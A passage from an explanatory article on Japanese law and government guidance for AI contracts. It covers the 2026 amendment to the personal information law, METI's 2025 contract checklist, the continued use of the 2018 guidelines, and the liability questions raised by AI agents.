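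The new Article 30-2 allows both without consent for producing statistics and similar results, including some AI development. The results must no longer correspond to particular individuals. The secretariat of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, sets out the conditions for sharing in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026):

- Both companies publish their names and describe what the recipient will make.
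- They agree in writing that the data serve only this purpose.
- The recipient does not use the data for anything else or pass them on, keeps them secure and deletes them when it no longer needs them.
- The supplier leaves out high-risk data that the project does not need, unless removing them is technically difficult.

The details depend on rules that the Commission was still preparing in October. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports that the draft would require a public web page naming both parties to each deal. Companies that keep their data partnerships confidential may therefore prefer to obtain consent or anonymise the data.

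Suppose several hospitals give patient records to a developer for a model that detects lung disease. The developer could not later use the records in an insurer's model for rating individual applicants, even if the hospitals agreed, because that is not the published purpose. Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, analysed the bill before it passed and advised companies to specify which stages of development may use the data, whether the developer may use them for benchmarks or other models, and who may receive the trained model. They doubt that a developer may always license the model freely, since this may depend on whether someone could recover personal data from it.

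An ordinary development contract, under which the vendor handles personal data on the client's behalf, remains a separate option. A new Article 30-3 directly forbids the vendor to use the data beyond the work the client has ordered. Watanabe and colleagues cite a vendor training its own general model as a typical violation. A vendor that wants to do this needs a legal basis other than the client's order, such as the new exception.

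The exception lifts only the personal information law's limits on purpose and consent. Companies still have to check the other classes in Fukuoka's scheme, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality or an earlier contract that forbids sharing.

According to Watanabe's newsletter on the debate, the main dispute in the Diet was whether companies should be able to share sensitive data, with names and addresses included, without consent. The Communist Party voted against the bill, and its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), objected that firms could pass on medical histories under patients' real names. The Commission considers the risk small because the resulting statistics or models do not correspond to individuals. But the recipient holds the original records during the project, so the risk depends largely on whether the regulator can enforce the limits on their use.

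The Act introduces fines based on the gains from certain violations and makes it easier for the Commission to issue orders. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Katsuya Uga, a scholar of administrative and information law, welcomed the stronger enforcement. Uga pointed out that the regulator had issued just one emergency order in twenty years under the old requirements.

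## Contracts for generative AI, 2023 to 2026

METI wrote its 2018 guidelines mainly for companies that ordered a custom model and negotiated the contract with the vendor. With generative AI, a company can instead subscribe to a finished service. It then usually accepts the vendor's standard terms, which it can rarely change.

METI dates this shift to about 2022 in its *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), a checklist for contracts on the use and development of AI. The 2018 guidelines were written for AI that recognises or classifies things, such as scratches on a product. Since then, more companies with little experience of AI or its legal problems have begun considering it. METI was concerned that these companies might overlook legal risks, or that vendors might use their data for unexpected purposes or pass it on.

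### Contracts as one tool among several

On 29 February 2024, Fukuoka lectured at the University of Tokyo on AI governance from the viewpoint of businesses and intellectual property. He adopted Hiroki Habuka's definition, under which governance aims to keep the risks of AI acceptable to those affected while getting the greatest value from it. With generative AI, a company may infringe copyright or privacy, mishandle personal data, leak secrets, or act on false or discriminatory output. It may also break the rules of a regulated profession, for instance by offering a service only lawyers or doctors may provide.

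Fukuoka described legal compliance, internal rules and contracts as ways for a company to control these risks. Compliance does not always give a clear answer, because the law has grey areas and legal risk is only one kind a business faces. He therefore recommended a risk-based approach, in which a company takes stronger measures against larger risks.

Internal rules include staff guidelines, approval procedures and training. Fukuoka's main example was a template from the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body. It tells staff to take care before entering other people's copyrighted works, personal data or another company's confidential information. It also warns them that an output may be false, infringe someone's rights or lack copyright protection.

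Fukuoka quoted OpenAI's then-current terms as an example of a contract. Customers promised that they had the rights needed to submit their inputs. They kept their rights in the inputs and owned the outputs, and OpenAI assigned them any rights it might have in the outputs. OpenAI could use the inputs and outputs to develop and improve its services.

Under the clause on outputs, OpenAI could assign customers only the rights it had, and AI output may have no copyright at all. A customer that "owns" a picture under these terms can enforce the clause against OpenAI, but it may have no claim against a competitor that copies the picture.

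A contract can forbid a vendor from training on a company's data, but the company needs an internal rule to stop employees from pasting the same data into a free service with different terms. Fukuoka concluded that no single tool, such as copyright law, could solve every problem, and suggested that companies and lawmakers needed to combine tools consistently.

### Nine points to check in a vendor's terms

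In 2025 Fukuoka explained to an education ministry audience how to read the terms of a generative AI service. He suggested nine questions:

- What do the terms forbid, such as entering certain personal data or misusing outputs?
- Who owns the intellectual property in the outputs, and how may the user use them?
- Does the vendor train its AI on the inputs?
- Does the vendor have a duty of confidentiality?
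- How does the vendor handle personal information?
- Is there a minimum age, if pupils will use the service?
- Must the user disclose that AI generated the output?
- Does the vendor exclude liability for losses?
- Which country's law applies, and where would the parties settle a dispute?

His 2024 list also included indemnities, under which one party covers certain losses of the other. The 2025 list omits them, but a company that publishes outputs should probably still look for an indemnity. If a third party sues the company for copyright infringement, a vendor's promise to pay may be worth more than ownership of the output.

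The terms for a generative AI service are usually spread across several documents. A vendor often has general terms for all its services, a separate privacy policy and extra terms for particular products, and a global vendor may add terms for individual countries. For ChatGPT, Fukuoka listed six kinds of document, including usage policies, a supplement on data processing and a separate agreement for businesses and developers. Google applies both its general terms and additional generative AI terms to Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot for individuals has its own terms alongside the company's services agreement, privacy statement and code of conduct. A user who reads only the main document may therefore miss a restriction or rely on consumer terms when a business agreement applies.

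Fukuoka suggested using a chatbot to help with this work and supplied a sample prompt. In it, he asks the chatbot for the relevant clause on each point, translated into Japanese if necessary, followed by a summary and advice for the user. The chatbot should consult the latest public terms and related policies, give the web addresses of its sources and mark anything unclear as ambiguous or not stated. He demonstrated the method in October 2025 by having ChatGPT (GPT-5) review Gemini's terms.

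He warned that chatbots hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, and that users cannot fully rely on their answers. The requested quotations and addresses make it easier to detect an invented clause but help less if the answer omits a real one. The sample prompt includes a request for advice suited to schools but covers only eight of the nine points, leaving out the minimum age. Fukuoka told users to adapt the prompt to their situation, and a school would need to add a question about the minimum age.

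### METI's 2025 checklist

METI published its checklist on 18 February 2025. Matsushita led the six-member study group behind it, and Nishimura & Asahi's *Checklist for Contracts Regarding AI Utilization and Development* describes him as a chief drafting member. Fukuoka was not in the group.

The checklist divides AI services into three types:

| Type | METI's example | Room to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
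| General-purpose service | A retailer enters customers' purchase records into a service based on a large language model and asks for an analysis of their tastes | Usually little, because the vendor offers everyone the same terms |
| Customised service | A vendor adapts a chatbot to a company's products, using another vendor's generative AI | Some, but the other vendor's terms limit what the first can promise |
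| New development | A manufacturer and a vendor build a system that detects faults early from the manufacturer's control programs and operating data | The most, because the parties negotiate an individual contract |

A vendor of customised services is itself a user of the general-purpose service on which its own is built. If the terms of that underlying service forbid something, the vendor can hardly allow its customer to do it. METI therefore suggests that customers also read the underlying terms where possible, though the vendor may be unable to disclose them.

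**When to accept standard terms.** METI says it may make sense to accept standard terms and change how staff use the service, unless the terms are unlawful or extremely unfavourable. Standard terms limit the vendor's risk, which may be why the price is reasonable. A risk on the checklist is not in itself a reason to demand changes or refuse to sign. For almost every point, the checklist includes a practical response, most often leaving unnecessary information out of the input.

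The study group had worried that readers would treat every item as compulsory. According to METI's *AI 利活用に伴う契約時の留意事項の検討 第 2 回検討会 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of its November 2024 meeting, members feared that a single unmet item could halt a project. Some also thought that sample clauses, though easy to understand, might suggest that no other wording was acceptable. The final version contains questions instead of sample clauses.

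### What vendors may do with inputs

A user should first check how the contract defines the input. METI warns that a vendor may be free to use any information outside that definition unless a law forbids it. Fukuoka described the same rule of free use for data in general.

METI then distinguishes three cases according to how the vendor uses the input for training.

**Using customers' input to train a service for everyone** carries the most risk. Terms may call this "improving the service", so customers have to look for that wording too. Information is generally difficult to remove from a model once the model has learned from it. A company's secret might appear in an answer to another customer and lose its legal protection as a trade secret. If the input contains personal data, the customer may need the consent of the people concerned.

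Entering data into a vendor's service could also breach the user's confidentiality agreement with a supplier, even if the personal information law allows it. A vendor that only processes personal data on the user's behalf is not a third party under that law, but it may well be one under the agreement.

METI does not consider such training improper in itself, since users may benefit from a better service. They should weigh that benefit against the value and sensitivity of what they provide.

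**Training only for the same user.** A vendor might use a company's internal documents to adapt a service that only that company uses. This removes or reduces some of the risks, but the terms may contain exceptions, the vendor may break its promise, or an attacker may steal the data. If the vendor uses a hospital's inputs to improve a service for the whole medical sector, METI treats this as training for everyone, even though the service is specialised.

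If the vendor does not use the input for training, the risks are often even lower. But the vendor still receives the input, so the user depends on the vendor's security and on how it handles data in practice.

Many vendors are foreign, which adds another difficulty. Under the law as METI described it in 2025, sending personal data to a third party abroad generally requires consent to that transfer. Exceptions include transfers to vendors in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom and to vendors that maintain equivalent protection. The law treats the transfer as one to the vendor's country, even if the vendor stores the data in another country.

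### Outputs and responsibility for the system

METI advises users to check whether they may use outputs commercially, pass them on or claim rights in them, and whether they must disclose the use of AI. Vendors of general-purpose services often refuse any warranty. Even a warranty cannot prevent an output from being wrong or infringing copyright, so METI wants a person to check outputs according to how the company will use them.

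For development contracts, the checklist gives less weight than the 2018 guidelines to the choice between a quasi-mandate and a contract for work. METI points out that these categories only supply default rules where the parties have not agreed otherwise. The result the user requires, and the standard it must meet, often matter more.

METI still accepts the 2018 argument that a vendor cannot easily guarantee a model's performance, especially in new development. But it distinguishes the model from the system that contains it. Engineers can design a system to allow for a model's errors, and in some cases the vendor could reasonably take some responsibility for whether the system works.

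A vendor that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model may be unable to promise that the model will never invent a refund policy, but it could promise that the chatbot will pass every refund request to an employee. If the chatbot fails to do that, the 2018 guidelines' warnings about unpredictable models are a weak excuse.

The parties may also disagree about what the project has created. Contracts often separate "foreground" intellectual property, which comes from the project, from "background" property, which each side holds independently of it. In a customised service, new components work together with the vendor's existing ones, and after years of changes it may be unclear which components came from the project. METI advises the parties to agree early on the boundary between the two categories.

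### Security and changing terms

The checklist gives much more detailed advice on security than on ownership. Vendors often keep their source code and detailed designs secret, and METI considers publicity material a poor guide to actual security. Users can instead check whether technical articles, papers and talks by the vendor's engineers agree with each other. They can also ask for a list of software components, an independent security certificate, a right of audit or a duty to keep access logs.

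A history of reported and repaired weaknesses can be a good sign, because it shows that outsiders have examined the software. Large programs inevitably contain errors, so if a very large one has almost no reported weaknesses, METI suspects that nobody has looked hard enough. A system is also only as secure as the weakest service it depends on, such as an external login service.

Article 548-4 of the Civil Code lets a vendor change certain standard terms after customers have accepted them, without each customer's consent, even if the change does not benefit customers generally. The change must be reasonable, and the vendor must announce the new terms and their starting date in advance, for instance online. Foreign vendors often choose foreign law, which may have different rules.

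A company could therefore check the terms, approve the service and later find that the vendor has started training on the company's inputs. METI recommends a system for monitoring changes, perhaps with a named person or department in charge. Monitoring is especially important for customised services, because a change in the underlying service's terms may force the vendor to change its own.

### How far the 2018 guidelines still apply

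The 2018 guidelines remain in use alongside the checklist. METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) first published the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI, in April 2024. The AI Guidelines for Business explain which parts of the 2018 guidelines companies can still rely on. Fukuoka joined their review committee that year. According to METI's *第5回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025), officials presented the checklist to that committee two days after publishing it.

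According to MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025), the 2018 explanations of AI technology, intellectual property, terms of use and the sharing of liability are still generally useful, as is the data section's account of how the law protects data. The model contracts are still worth consulting, but companies need to compare them carefully with their actual transaction. For newer kinds of contract, the ministries refer readers to the checklist.

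The ministries' main reservation about the 2018 guidelines is that they consider only a vendor and a user. Today one company may train a model, a second build chat software around it, a third adapt the software to an industry, and a fourth use the result to serve consumers. If the model's developer had to pay for every loss, it would bear risks it cannot control. The ministries observe that such one-sided arrangements tend to arise where bargaining power is unequal, but add that the developer of a very influential model may have to control a wider range of risks than others.

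They recommend that the companies involved share new risks, consider insurance and revise their contracts when circumstances change. A contract still cannot stop an injured outsider from suing a company in the chain or demanding an explanation. Each company should therefore keep logs and other evidence of what it did, although disclosing this evidence may reveal security weaknesses or help competitors.

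Version 1.2 of the guidelines came out on 31 March 2026. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026) still lists the appendix on the 2018 guidelines, and MIC's full text makes the same points as the previous year's. The ministries kept the statement that six years had passed since the 2018 guidelines, although nearly eight had.

### AI agents and the revised book

The ministries also used version 1.2 to respond to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the guidelines identify the risks of unintended actions, more opportunities for attackers and greater difficulty of control. Suggested precautions include human judgement at suitable points and giving an agent only the access it needs. However, the appendix on contracts does not mention agents, and the 2025 checklist has no separate section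 on them.

A few months earlier, in October 2023, Fukuoka and Matsushita had published the first edition of their book on the legal risks of generative AI. It explained the risks to copyright, personal information, portrait rights and trade secrets for business readers. The expanded edition of December 2025 has 335 pages, up from 303. The National Diet Library's record lists an overview and two basic chapters, one on developing and training AI and the other on generating and using outputs. The two advanced chapters cover points to watch when developing generative AI systems (chapter 4) and the legal risks of AI providers and similar companies (chapter 5).

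According to the publisher's summary, the book also covers the risks of automation by AI agents, though none of the five chapter titles mentions them. Fukuoka and Matsushita's revised edition is Fukuoka's latest known work on the subject, and it appeared before the government's main 2026 publications on agents.

One of these was METI's April 2026 guide to civil liability, *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*. According to METI's overview, the guide covers harm to third parties and the rules that apply where no contract settles the matter. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on or that replaces them (One Asia Lawyers Group 2026, *日本の AI 法制*). METI (2026) discusses agents in a supplementary case and refers readers to its contract guidelines for contractual matters. PwC (2026) recommends the guide to companies considering agents because it suggests how to reduce their risk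 of paying damages for negligence.

Suppose a warehouse company uses an agent to direct its robots, and a robot injures a visitor. The visitor has no contract with the agent's vendor, so tort law decides who must pay compensation. If the warehouse company has to pay, its contract with the vendor will largely determine whether it can recover any of the money. If the contract is for a general-purpose service and has a broad disclaimer, the company may have to bear the whole loss, even if the agent's mistake caused the accident.
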